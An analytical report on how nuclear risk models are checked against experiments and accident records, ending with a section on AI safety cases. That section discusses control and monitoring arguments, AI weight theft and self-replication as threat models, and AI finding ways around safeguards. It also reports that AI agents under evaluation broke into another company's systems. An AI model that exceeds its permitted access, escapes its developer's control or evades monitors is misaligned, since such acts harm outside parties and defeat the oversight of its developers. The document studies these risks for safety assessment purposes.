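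The predicted failure probabilities for the second feed-and-bleed deadline were too high. Most analysis teams assumed that a crew that had missed the first deadline would be more likely to miss the next. But the crews kept receiving new information, and all seven acted soon after missing the first deadline. Under THERP's high dependence, the chance of seeing no failures among seven crews would be less than 1 percent, so the result casts doubt on that assumption. Under moderate dependence, the chance would be about 30 percent, so the experiment can't rule out moderate dependence.

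Even after the researchers removed the highest and lowest predictions, those for the same action spanned a factor of about 30 to 100 for the tube rupture and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. No method's predictions were consistently cautious or optimistic. NRC warned that this matters in practice because regulators often assume that a particular method gives high values and is safe to use for screening.

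### The American follow-up

Most methods at Halden had only one team applying them, so the researchers could not separate a method's effect from that of the people using it. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a second experiment with four crews at an American plant's training simulator. Nine teams of analysts made predictions, with at least two teams using each of the four main methods. These analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the instructors.

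All four crews failed the hardest task, which was to respond to a loss of cooling to the coolant pump seals while a failed electrical panel filled the control room with alarms. They had to stop the coolant pumps within a minute of recognizing the loss, and start another pump before the seals reached 230 degrees Fahrenheit. In a loss of feedwater, all four crews started feed and bleed in time, but three of the four failed to deal in time with a later tube rupture that the loss of feedwater had masked. All three crews observed in an ordinary tube rupture succeeded.

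The plant model described by Thornsbury and colleagues gives an error probability of 18 in 10,000 for a task similar to the seal task. That figure isn't directly comparable with the simulator results, because the simulator task had a stricter criterion, an extra step and a deliberate distraction. But an average error probability can be low even if nearly every crew fails in some conditions, and those conditions may account for much of the risk.

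The feed-and-bleed deadline in this experiment depended on whether the crew shut down the reactor by hand. A crew that did so had 45 minutes, while one that waited for the automatic shutdown, which came within about a minute of the loss of feedwater, would have had only 13. A model needs separate error probabilities for the two cases, but all four crews shut down by hand, so the experiment produced no data on the shorter deadline.

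Teams that used the same method usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The widest disagreement, a factor of about 1,000, was over the ordinary tube rupture, although every team correctly ranked it as the easiest task. Liao and colleagues took this as a sign that analysts have no common view of how often a good crew fails under good conditions. They also found that analysts disagreed about how long actions take, which steps to count and how much distractions delay them. When time is short, small differences in these estimates can greatly change the error probability.

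### What small samples leave open

If 14 crews all succeed, the true failure probability could still be as high as 19 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 successes without a failure, and below one in a thousand would take about 3,000. Ordinary PRA models use error probabilities in that range for easy actions, so an experiment with 14 crews can't check them. It can reveal estimates that are far too optimistic for hard actions, where several crews fail.

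The experiments also covered only control room work, so they can't be used to estimate how long it takes to drag a cable through debris. The designers made some scenarios much harder than those in a normal PRA, so the failure counts don't measure the everyday safety of nuclear plants.

The qualitative observations may be more useful than the counts. Some crews followed a procedure word for word even when they could see that it didn't fit, and even waited for conditions to get worse so that a written criterion would apply. Others skipped steps or stopped watching a trend too early. Crews with the same training took different routes through the same procedures, so they saw each cue at different times. Most HRA methods, however, assume that crews behave in much the same way.

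Kim, Chang and Park (2022) derived error probabilities from two of the larger collections of simulator data now available, the NRC's SACADA and South Korea's HuREX. Idaho National Laboratory has reexamined HuREX and its own experiments for the NRC, which needed data from fully digital control rooms. The laboratory's experiments included 36 professional and 36 student operators on simplified simulators, and the student errors that Yang and Park analyzed in 2026 come from these experiments. More trials reduce statistical uncertainty, but someone still has to judge how a student at a simplified simulator compares with a professional crew in a real emergency.

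### What operators did in four accidents

Evidence from real accidents avoids the question of whether people behave naturally in a simulator. On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks around cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled Unit 1's emergency cooling systems. The crew opened relief valves to lower the pressure, then supplied water with condensate booster pumps, which normally help feed the reactor. That evening they lost control of the relief valves, and the pressure rose too high for those pumps. For several hours the main source of water was a control rod drive pump with a modest flow, but the fuel stayed covered.

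An event tree that credited only the emergency systems would have counted the Browns Ferry fire as core damage. The NRC's later simulations support crediting the control rod drive pumps, but the crew had to find this solution during the fire.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979, operators overrode a working safety system. A relief valve stuck open after the plant lost feedwater. The control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the crew believed that it had closed. Emergency water injection started automatically, but the operators cut it back within minutes because a misleading water level made them think the reactor had too much water. More than two hours passed before they closed the backup valve, and about half of the core melted.

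The Halden experiment with the false "closed" indicator recreated part of this accident, and all seven crews missed the five-minute deadline. It did not test whether they would also have cut back the injection. PRA models usually include the chance that operators fail to start something, but less often the chance that they turn off equipment the core needs, so a model may count a system as successful because its pumps can run.

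The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main feedwater on June 9, 1985. An operator pressed the wrong buttons and cut off the standby supply to both steam generators, and the standby pumps then tripped because their turbines ran too fast. Operators went to the equipment, opened valves and restarted the pumps by hand, while another operator brought a separate startup pump into service. Feedwater returned after about 12 minutes. The procedure called for feed and bleed during that time, but the shift supervisor held off because he expected to get the feedwater back.

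The Davis-Besse crew failed if the criterion was to start feed and bleed when the procedure called for it, but succeeded, like the Halden crews that delayed, if the criterion was to keep the core cool. Giving general credit for such a delay would be risky, because the supervisor could not be certain that the pumps would restart.

At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the crew of Unit 1 needed to vent the containment building to relieve its pressure. The plant manager ordered preparations just after midnight on March 12. Without power or compressed air, operators could not open the valves from the control room. They waited for confirmation that nearby residents had left, then went into the dark reactor building. One team partly opened a valve by hand, but high radiation forced the next team to turn back. Workers eventually connected a portable air compressor. The pressure fell at about 2:30 in the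 afternoon, more than 14 hours after the order, when the core had already melted.

Venting was in the plant's emergency procedures, so an analyst might have credited it as a planned action that takes minutes. In the accident it failed nearly every feasibility test, including access, staffing and power for the valves. The core damage that made venting urgent also produced the radiation that kept people away. The crew therefore lost access earlier than a deadline based on the building's pressure would suggest.

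Four accidents can't provide an error rate, because people study these cases for their unusual events and nobody has a list of all the occasions when crews faced similar problems. At Browns Ferry and Davis-Besse, operators knew what the reactor needed and could reach equipment that would supply it. An analyst can look for those conditions before giving credit for improvisation. When instruments mislead the crew or nobody can reach the equipment, extra time may help very little.

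### Credit for portable pumps and generators

American plants added portable equipment after Fukushima because the NRC ordered them to prepare for an indefinite loss of permanent electric power. Dennis and Campbell explain that plants have to keep the core and the spent fuel cool and protect the containment building. They can use installed equipment such as steam-driven pumps, the portable equipment on site, and additional equipment from two regional centers.

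In a PRA, deploying each portable pump or generator is a manual action with a long timeline. The crew must first declare that the power loss will be prolonged. Suppose the batteries last eight hours and staff need four hours to bring a generator from storage, connect it and start it. The crew must then make the declaration within four hours, perhaps while colleagues are still trying to repair the installed diesels. If those repairs seem close to success, the crew has a reason to wait, as the Davis-Besse supervisor did.

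Dennis and Campbell list the time of the declaration among the uncertainties that their simulations would examine, along with how long the batteries last and how much water the portable pumps deliver. The results would help set the success criterion but would not provide failure rates for the equipment. Some plant owners have sought credit for portable equipment in accidents other than the prolonged blackouts for which the NRC required it. Those accidents may have different deadlines, and their procedures may not tell the crew to fetch the equipment.

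Reliability data for portable equipment are harder to interpret than data for installed equipment. Installed diesels have decades of records from tests and real demands, but plants brought in most of their portable equipment after the 2012 order. Routinely testing a generator in its storage building also doesn't test hauling it across the site or connecting it to the plant. An analyst who borrows a failure rate from an installed diesel assumes that both machines receive similar maintenance and face similar conditions. That assumption may be optimistic, and the analyst should test how much it affects the results.

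Staff performance may matter more than equipment reliability. Suppose staff fail to deploy a generator in time on one occasion in ten, and the generator fails on one occasion in fifty. The combined failure probability is 0.118. Doubling the generator's failure rate raises this only to 0.136, while halving the staff's failure rate lowers it to 0.069. More equipment tests would do little to narrow the estimate in this example. A timed drill at night, with the normal shift and a blocked road, would provide better evidence about whether the plant can meet its deadline.

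## Comparing whole risk models with each other and with experience

A risk model combines thousands of assumptions about equipment, deadlines, repairs and people. Some raise the calculated core damage frequency and others lower it, so a list of them doesn't show whether the total is too high or too low. Analysts have looked for an overall bias by changing many assumptions in one model, by comparing models of similar plants, and by comparing the results with accidents and near misses.

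### Ten assumptions in fire models

The strongest complaints about excessive caution have concerned fire. In 2004 the NRC began to let plant owners use risk analysis to meet its fire protection requirements. *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism*, by Siu, Coyne and colleagues at the NRC, reports that in applications for 20 reactors, the core damage frequency from fire averaged about 40 in a million per reactor-year. Fire made up an average of about 70 percent of the total core damage frequency, so a bias in the fire models would affect most of the reported risk.

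Most applicants followed guidance that the NRC and EPRI published in 2005. Saunders and Burns (2014), two industry consultants, argued in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models* that the industry adopted this guidance before pilot plants had properly tested it. They relaxed ten assumptions, one at a time, in the fire models of three American plants with different designs. The table shows how much each change lowered the fire CDF.

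| Change to the model | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer ignition frequencies | 21% | 25% | 21% |
| More credit for controls on combustible material | 3% | 11% | 7% |
| New data on equipment that starts or moves by itself | 41% | 22% | 30% |
| Separate treatment of each type of electrical cabinet | 65% | 8% | 12% |
| Crews keep fires from growing | 64% | 1% | 4% |
| Cabinet fires release less heat | 69% | 72% | 34% |
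| Operators err no more often than without a fire | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| Reactor trips only if the fire is known to cause it | 21% | 4% | 13% |
| Crew never has to leave the control room | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Credit for restoring grid power | 10% | 18% | 1% |

The effect of fire growth varied most between plants. Under the guidance, the probability that a fire is still burning never falls below 1 in 1,000, however long people have fought it. NRC reviewers took this to mean that the fire could keep growing until it destroyed the room. Saunders and Burns assumed that operators and firefighters would contain it, for example by cutting the power to a burning cabinet. Whether this difference in assumptions mattered depended on the plant's layout.

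Several of the changes are more optimistic than a best estimate. In the heat release study, cabinet fires were too small to damage the cables they threatened. The human error study assumed that a fire puts no extra burden on the crew, and the control room study deleted the sequences in which the crew has to leave. These results are closer to an upper limit on how much each assumption could add to the risk estimate than to a measurement of its bias.

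The reductions for Plant 1 can add up to 350 percent only because they overlap, with two changes sometimes removing the same accident sequence. Saunders and Burns therefore calculated three combined estimates for each plant. The upper estimate followed the 2005 guidance strictly and was above 100 in a million per year. The nominal estimate included the first four changes in the table, which had some support from newer guidance, tests or an industry review. It was below 100 in a million per year at every plant and could be less than half the upper estimate. The lower estimate included all ten changes and was up to about ten times lower than the upper one, which made fire risk comparable to the risk from internal events. Caution had also distorted the ranking of fires, since one scenario's share at one plant rose from about 5 percent in the upper estimate to 40 percent in the lower.

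The NRC resisted several of these changes. It accepted the newer ignition frequencies, which left out fires before 1991, only if owners also tested their results with the older ones. It refused extra credit for a strictly controlled spot within a larger area. An industry panel approved the separate treatment of cabinets, but a dissenting opinion held that detailed fire modeling would give comparable results. The NRC declined to endorse the method. Saunders and Burns replied that each of the three plants had layouts where detailed modeling did not give comparable results. The NRC also rejected lower heat release rates for cabinets because it was planning more fire tests.

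One set of tests showed why the regulator might want to wait. A fire can damage a control cable so that a valve opens or a pump starts without a command. The 2005 guidance halved the probability of this for circuits with a certain kind of transformer, and owners generally applied the reduction. Joint cable-fire tests by the NRC and EPRI did not support it, and in June 2013 the NRC stopped accepting it. The industry considered the guidance too cautious, but this assumption in it was optimistic. The same test program produced the draft data behind the reductions of 22 to 41 percent in the table, so the experiments raised some estimates and lowered others.

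The argument was still going on years later, when the NRC and the industry held a teleconference on the realism of fire models (Mehta, 2020, *Summary of the December 3, 2019 Category 2 Public Meeting*). One item was whether to change the risk criteria that let owners approve some fire protection changes themselves.

### Predicted fires and recorded ones

The industry's main evidence of bias was that serious fires had been rarer than the methods predicted. Pietrangelo (2009) wrote to the NRC's chairman on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, that the methods predicted more than 100 severe fires would have spread at plants, contrary to experience. Chapman (2014) told the NRC that caution is prudent in decisions but that results should agree with operating experience.

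Fire counts alone aren't enough to test an estimate of core damage frequency. Siu and colleagues report that reviewers classed only 28 of 1,695 fires from 1990 to 2009 as "challenging," but the reviewers judged how much each fire affected its surroundings without considering how important the damaged equipment was. No fire has caused core damage at an American plant.

The NRC analysts therefore used precursors, events that would have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. A risk model gives each precursor a conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event of that kind would lead to core damage. Adding these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of the CDF.

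For fires, the comparison depends almost entirely on the 1975 Browns Ferry fire. The analysts gave it a conditional probability of 0.20, and other estimates run from 0.03 to 0.40. The probabilities for all the later fire precursors in the study add up to about 0.001. The precursor estimate is somewhat higher than the one from the plants' fire models if Browns Ferry is included, and far lower if it is left out.

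Siu and colleagues judged that leaving out Browns Ferry probably gives a better picture of today's plants, because owners changed their fire protection substantially after new rules in 1980. On that basis they found "mild support" for the claim that fire models are conservative, but could not estimate by how much. They were uneasy about discarding the worst event on record. One of its lessons was to put water on electrical fires promptly, yet reluctance to use water helped delay firefighters again in 1995. Many of the reported fire CDFs also took credit for improvements that owners had only planned, so the figures for the plants as they stood may have been higher.

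HazTechRisk, a group critical of PRA, argued for a stricter standard in its comments on a draft NRC report on fire data. It said that nobody can verify a fire model without data on fires that ended in core damage. Precursors don't meet this standard, because the last step, from fire to core damage, still comes from a model.

### Japanese and American reactors of the same generation

Since the Fukushima accident, Japan has required plant owners to carry out a PRA every five years and publish the results. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the core damage frequency from internal events at full power for 11 Japanese pressurized-water reactors and 26 American ones of the same generation. The average was 2.5 in a million per reactor-year for the Japanese reactors and 24 in a million for the American ones. Takahama Units 3 and 4,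 at 0.75 in a million, had a lower frequency than one of the newer designs that American companies had proposed to build.

The American figures in the paper are slightly inconsistent. The summary gives 3.9 in a million as the lowest American value, but the list of plants includes Comanche Peak at 1.22 in a million, about the same as Japan's Ohi plant. The 26 listed units average about 18 in a million, so the ratio between the countries is about seven instead of nine, which is still large.

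Narukawa and colleagues tested several explanations. American figures may include floods inside the plant, which Japanese analysts usually count separately, so the researchers subtracted the flood risk where they could identify it. Most of the American figures are also older, dating from license renewals in the 2000s and 2010s, while the Japanese ones are from 2022 to 2025. The researchers found no clear tendency for newer assessments to give lower values. The evidence for this is limited, though, because the only American assessment from the 2020s, for Comanche Peak, gives the lowest value on the list.

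Component data probably explain part of the difference. An earlier study found that Japanese analysts tend to use lower failure rates for emergency diesels and several kinds of pump, sometimes by a factor of about ten, though not for every component. Nobody has published a Japanese CDF recalculated with American failure rates, so the size of this effect is unknown. The lower rates could reflect better maintenance or different ways of counting failures.

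Loss of electric power is a major part of the risk at many American plants, which suggests that differences in outage frequencies and credit for recovery help explain the gap. But the gap remains without it, since several American plants still have a risk of between 1 and 10 in a million, or more, from other causes such as pipe breaks. Among Japanese plants, only Sendai and Genkai have published the matching breakdown.

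Equipment accounts for some of the differences within Japan. Four of the Japanese units switch the emergency pumps from their tank to recirculation automatically, so their models don't depend on an operator switching them in time. Their CDFs average about 1 in a million, compared with 3.4 in a million for the seven units that switch manually. Takahama Units 3 and 4 also have three relief valves for feed and bleed, while the other Japanese units have two. But eight of the listed American units also switch automatically, and their CDFs average 8.2 in a million, about eight times the average for the four Japanese units.

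Japanese plants also added backup equipment after Fukushima, including a separate protected facility for controlling an accident. An earlier assessment found that this facility cut the CDF roughly in half, and that other equipment required by the new rules had a comparable effect. Narukawa and colleagues concluded that a factor of two can't explain a tenfold difference. But if the two effects multiply, they give a factor of four, which would account for a large part of a sevenfold gap. Most of the American assessments were done before plants there had their own portable equipment.

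The published figures are not detailed enough to separate these causes from differences in maintenance, crew training, human reliability analysis or the treatment of common-cause failures. Someone with access to the models could swap one set of inputs at a time, as Saunders and Burns did with the fire models. Without that, the comparison shows that the models differ but not which country's results are closer to the truth.

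The history of the Japanese figures gives some reason to suspect that they are optimistic. Many Japanese plants now report a higher CDF than in 2004, even though they have added safety equipment since then. American figures have tended to fall since the 1990s. Narukawa and colleagues infer that the earlier Japanese models may have lacked defensible data and assumptions, and connect this with what George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, called Japan's "10⁻⁶ culture." The rise is evidence that the old figures were too low, but it doesn't show that the new ones still are.

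### What the accident record can rule out

After Fukushima, critics pointed out that major accidents had happened far more often than risk models seemed to predict. Apostolakis started a project at the NRC to answer them, and it became the guide to PRA by Siu and colleagues. The guide collects estimates of accident frequency that divide the number of accidents by the years reactors have operated, and the results depend on what each author counts.

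| Accidents and reactors counted | Core damage accidents per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Eleven accidents at power reactors worldwide, including early ones | 800 |
| Six accidents worldwide, after dropping doubtful cases | 400 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, each counted once | 200 |
| Three Fukushima units, among boiling-water reactors with similar containment buildings | 2,000 |
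| Three Mile Island alone, among American reactors | 300 |

For comparison, PRAs for 61 American reactors that covered fires, earthquakes and other hazards as well as internal events gave an average of about 50 in a million. According to the guide, the worldwide figures wrongly treat all reactors as interchangeable and unchanging. A boiling-water reactor in Japan and one in Illinois face different hazards, and the results of American PRAs alone differ by more than a factor of ten. Owners have also rebuilt much of their safety equipment because of the accidents counted in the worldwide figures.

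Critics of PRA reply that experts who call every reactor unique may end up saying that nobody can assign a risk to any particular plant, as *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) notes. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, add that most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few vendors and face similar kinds of accident. Pooling them is a reasonable way to estimate the rough average risk, but not the risk at one site.

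Even a rough average can rule out some values. Wheatley and colleagues count about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. If the average CDF had been 10 in a million, the expected number of accidents would be 0.15, and the chance of three or more separate accidents would be about 1 in 2,000. At 100 in a million, the expected number would be 1.5 and the chance about 19 percent. The record fits the higher figure but is hard to reconcile with the lower one as a historical average. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately would make the lower figure even less plausible, although one tsunami hit all of them.

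The American record alone is much weaker evidence. If the average core damage frequency (CDF) were 50 in a million per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident over the guide's 3,840 reactor-years would be 17 percent, so Three Mile Island doesn't show that current models' estimates are too low. The guide's range for the American CDF, based on that single accident, is 10 to 800 in a million per reactor-year.

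*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports a larger discrepancy. Using a database of 99 nuclear incidents, it concludes that the frequency of events costing more than a billion dollars is underestimated about a hundredfold. These costs include property damage and lost production, which can be large even when the core is undamaged, so the result is more relevant to financial risk than to the accuracy of the CDF.

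Parts of the models agree better with experience. The NRC compared the failure rates in older PRAs with operating records and found them generally consistent. For whole safety systems, the PRA estimates agreed reasonably well with those from operating records for four of the five types it examined, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Early analysts who had to guess how often initiating events would occur generally guessed too high. These checks cover single components and systems, which fail often enough for their failures to be counted. They can't show whether a model has missed a way for several systems to fail together.

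More experience won't settle the matter soon. Suppose the American average really is 50 in a million and there are 100 reactors. The chance of an accident somewhere in the country is then about 5 percent in ten years, so a single accident within a decade would suggest, but not prove, that the models are too optimistic. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true figure is below 50 in a million, the fleet would have to run for about 600 years without an accident, and owners will have replaced or rebuilt every plant long before then.

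### Near misses in place of accidents

Precursors are much more common than accidents. Wheatley and colleagues applied the method of the NRC's fire study to precursors of all kinds, and found that the American CDF fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island. They list 327 American precursors from 1980 onward. The conditional probabilities that these events would lead to an accident add up to only about 0.2 expected accidents in 3,440 reactor-years.

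| Region | CDF per million reactor-years, without the largest accidents | Added by the largest accidents |
|---|---|---|
| United States, full history | 250 | 230 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States, from 1980 | 60 | – |
| Northern and western Europe and Canada | 110 | – |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 140 | 1,210 (Fukushima Daiichi and neighboring Daini) |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 480 | 430 (Chernobyl) |

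The American figure from 1980 is close to the average of 50 in a million from the 61 PRAs. Taken at face value, this suggests that the American models have no large bias in either direction.

The agreement is partly built in, because a risk model supplies the conditional probability for each American precursor. If the model leaves out a way for an accident to get worse, both estimates will be too low. This is a real concern, since Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30 percent of the notable precursors between 2000 and 2010. The figures outside the United States are even rougher, because the researchers converted scores on an international severity scale into probabilities to get them.

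The method can also overestimate risk. Treating Three Mile Island as a full accident gives it a probability of 1, although the stuck valve might have closed and the same circumstances would not always have led to core damage. Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom works at a Swiss nuclear plant, say this gives such accidents too much weight. The Japanese row shows how much a single event can change a near-miss estimate. The estimate for Japan would have been near 140 in a million before the March 2011 tsunami, which raised it almost tenfold.

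### The argument that the calculated frequency is always too low

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the usual calculation is optimistic however good the data are. In its simplest form the calculation is

CDF = λ × p,

where λ is the average frequency of initiating events and p is the fraction of time that the plant's protection is out of action. Multiplying the two averages is correct only if initiating events are no more likely when the protection is down than at any other time. If the two go together, the true value is

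CDF = λ × p + c,

where c is the average covariance between the rate of initiating events and the state of the protection.

Suppose, for example, that storms occupy 10 percent of the year. Initiating events arrive at a rate of 0.4 per year during storms and 0.1 otherwise, and the protection is down 4 percent of the time during storms and 1 percent otherwise. The averages are 0.13 per year and 1.3 percent, and their product is 0.0017 per year. Calculating storms and calm weather separately gives 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0025 per year, so the product of the averages is about a third too low.

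Wortman and colleagues claim that c can never be negative. An initiating event may break the protection, as when the tsunami destroyed diesel generators at Fukushima, but it will not repair protection that was already broken. They conclude that the calculated CDF is always too low, that no one can use operating data to find out by how much, and that regulators should stop using it. They also object that a long-run frequency may not exist for a plant whose equipment and climate keep changing.

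The claim about the sign of c doesn't follow, because owners can plan maintenance for times when trouble is unlikely. If the plant in the example did so, its protection might be down 0.5 percent of the time in storms and 2 percent in calm weather. The simple product would then be 0.0024 per year, higher than the true frequency of 0.0020. Analysts can also improve on the simple product by giving severe storms a separate branch, as in the outage models.

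A better reason to suspect optimism is that models omit accident sequences, and each omission lowers the calculated CDF. The NRC guide acknowledges that no PRA is complete and that analysts have had to add whole classes of accident later. The Reactor Safety Study treated fire only cursorily, and analysts developed detailed fire models after the Browns Ferry accident. French analysts later showed that the risk while a reactor is shut down can match the risk at full power in some conditions. In both cases the earlier totals were too low, and adjusting the models' assumptions about pumps, deadlines or error probabilities would not have revealed why.

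## Published proposals for AI safety cases and what they count as success

Nuclear analysts can compare their models with decades of reactor operation. AI developers replace their most capable systems every few months, so they have little experience with any one system, and their safety cases depend more on argument. The published proposals describe how a developer could justify a claim that a system is safe, but they are not evidence that any system is safe.

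In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step framework that much of the later work builds on. It is modeled on a method in which engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail and trace the effects. First, the developer describes the decision and the whole system, including the AI models, the ordinary software around them and the people who work with them, such as contractors who review suspicious outputs. Second, the developer replaces the vague claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe with a list of unacceptable outcomes. Third, the developer justifies assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its behavior.

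The developer then divides the system into subsystems, such as one AI agent and the program that monitors its outputs. In the last two steps, the developer argues that no subsystem is likely to cause a listed outcome by itself, and then that no combination of subsystems is likely to cause one.

These arguments can take four forms. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the AI is too weak to cause the outcome even without restrictions. In a control argument, the developer claims that restrictions would stop the AI from causing it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the AI could cause the outcome but reliably won't. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of another AI system that has already earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in this order as their systems become more powerful.

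### What the example outcomes leave open

The unacceptable outcomes serve the same purpose as "core damage" in a reactor model. The table lists three of Clymer and colleagues' examples, with questions a developer would still have to answer before anyone could test the claim.

| Outcome to prevent | Deadline | Duration | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights leave the server | Does it count if staff stop the transfer halfway? | Must the weights stay secure after the developer retires the model? | Does someone have to notice the transfer? |
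| Terrorists use the AI to develop a biological weapon | How many answers can they get before the developer cuts them off? | What if they use the answers a year later? | Who reviews the suspicious conversations? |
| The AI survives and copies itself on the internet until it has significant money | Is the first copy a failure, or only the money? | How long must the developer keep searching for copies? | Will other companies shut down copies on their computers? |

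The first outcome is the easiest to check, because an engineer can find out where a file is. But the same equipment could pass or fail depending on whether the developer counts any transfer as a failure or only a complete copy. The developer can rely on an alarm and a quick response to prevent a complete copy, but preventing any transfer requires a barrier that works before any data leaves.

Clymer and colleagues require a safety case to show that the probability of a catastrophe during the "deployment window" is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1 percent. The window is the period during which the system operates in its setting. If someone steals the model's weights on the last day, a catastrophe could follow long after the window closes, and this criterion would not count it. A reactor model with a 24-hour mission time has the same weakness if the core is still heating up when the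 24 hours end.

Their definition doesn't fix the length of the window, so the example threshold could be strict or lax. If the window is one month and the developer renews the case every month at the same level of risk, the probability of a catastrophe within a year is 1 − 0.999¹², or 1.2 percent. If the window is five years, the probability is about 0.02 percent per year.

How low each subsystem's probability of failure must be also depends on the number of subsystems, and a developer may run millions of copies of a model. Suppose there are a million copies, any one of which could cause the outcome, and they fail independently. To keep the total probability below 0.1 percent, each copy's probability of failure must be below one in a billion. However, the copies share the same weights, and if a flaw makes them all fail on the same occasions, one in a thousand is enough. Shared causes make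 standby pumps less reliable as a group, because one working pump may be sufficient. With AI copies, one failure is sufficient for harm, so failures that coincide lower the calculated probability of harm. The harm may be much worse, though, because a million copies misbehave at once.

### The objection that the safety case comes too late

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York object to this whole line of work. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, concentrate on the decision to deploy.

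Feakins and colleagues compare AI safety cases with the safety argument for aircraft engines. Engineers test an engine by firing birds into it, but this test is only one step in a long argument. The engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. In an AI safety case, as they describe it, the developer justifies release by reporting that it looked for dangerous behavior in a finished system and didn't find any.

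A developer who starts at that point has already missed some of the best opportunities to remove a hazard. It could have changed the training data to limit what the model knows about chemical or biological weapons, or checked whether a new design would hide the model's reasoning from the people supervising it and, if so, decided not to build it. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written after these decisions can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the developer already wanted to do.

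They also find faults in how AI researchers construct the arguments. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. A developer would normally have to state a success condition in that missing argument.

The two groups also disagree about how to challenge a safety case. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write an opposing "risk case", so that the evaluator hears both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

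The best reply from the AI side is that developers have less control over their product than engine makers do. An engineer knows fairly well how a chosen alloy will behave, but a developer who chooses training data doesn't know exactly which abilities the model will acquire. Careful decisions during development therefore provide less assurance, and tests have to provide more. Some of the AI literature also covers stages other than release. Under the proposal in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers would explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, with development including design, training and the application of safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a system after release and to withdraw its certificate if the safety argument no longer holds.

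This reply justifies a heavy reliance on tests, but it also strengthens the case for starting early. If training can produce unexpected abilities, the system may be dangerous before anyone decides whether to release it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety case limited to public release would not have covered those agents.

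### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

PRA can help assessors look for hazards more systematically and combine them into an estimate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for general-purpose AI systems, with a workbook to guide the assessor. The assessor starts from a list of the system's aspects, such as its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and asks what harm each could lead to. For each hazard, the assessor traces a chain of causes from the system to its effects on society, working forward from causes, as in an event tree, and backward from harms, as in a fault tree. The assessor then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is and records the evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

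Wisakanto and colleagues explain why they couldn't simply copy the nuclear method. An analyst can find a failure rate for each generator, transformer and breaker in a power system and combine the rates according to how the parts are connected, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. The network's behavior may also change when the developer trains it further or gives it new tools, which makes old failure data less relevant. And unlike a pump, an AI system can search for and discover ways around a safeguard that its designers never considered.

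They therefore ask assessors for ranges, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. This is more honest when there are few data, but the ranges widen quickly when multiplied. Suppose a chain has three steps, and the assessor puts the probability of each between 1 and 10 percent. The probability of the whole chain is then between one in a million and one in a thousand. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 32 in a million. A cautious assessor who uses the top of each range gets a result about 32 times higher, which equals the example threshold of 0.1 percent. In such a case, the decision may depend more on how the assessor handles the ranges than on what is known about the system.

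The method's strength is that assessors must write down their assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that existing AI evaluations often leave assumptions undocumented, so outsiders can't tell which safety claims would fail if an assumption were wrong.

### Following one argument to a number

A short argument by Clymer and colleagues depends heavily on such assumptions. They offer it as the reasoning behind a promise by the AI company Anthropic to secure its models' weights if the models became able to survive and copy themselves on the internet. The argument is that AI systems are likely to be safe if they can't copy themselves in this way, or if their weights are secure and the developer monitors their actions on its servers well enough.

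An analyst can turn this argument into a small fault tree. The argument fails if the system can copy itself and either the security or the monitoring fails. Clymer and colleagues give no probabilities for it, so the ones in the table are invented.

| Failure | Probability | Where success is assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The system can copy itself, although tests suggest that it can't | 0.20 | The tests would have revealed the ability |
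| The weights are not secure | 0.01 | The protection works against every likely thief, for as long as the weights are dangerous |
| The monitoring is not good enough | 0.05 | Someone notices a harmful action and stops it in time |

If the failures are independent, the probability that the argument fails is

0.20 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.012,

or 1.2 percent. This isn't the probability of a catastrophe, because the system might never try to do any harm.

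The phrase "well enough" in the description of monitoring matters most. If the 0.05 came from a test of whether the monitor raises an alarm, and staff stop the action in time after only half of the alarms, then monitoring succeeds 47.5 percent of the time and the probability that the argument fails rises to nearly 11 percent. The AI and the monitor are the same in both calculations, but the first counts an alarm as a success and the second counts only a harmful action that someone stopped.

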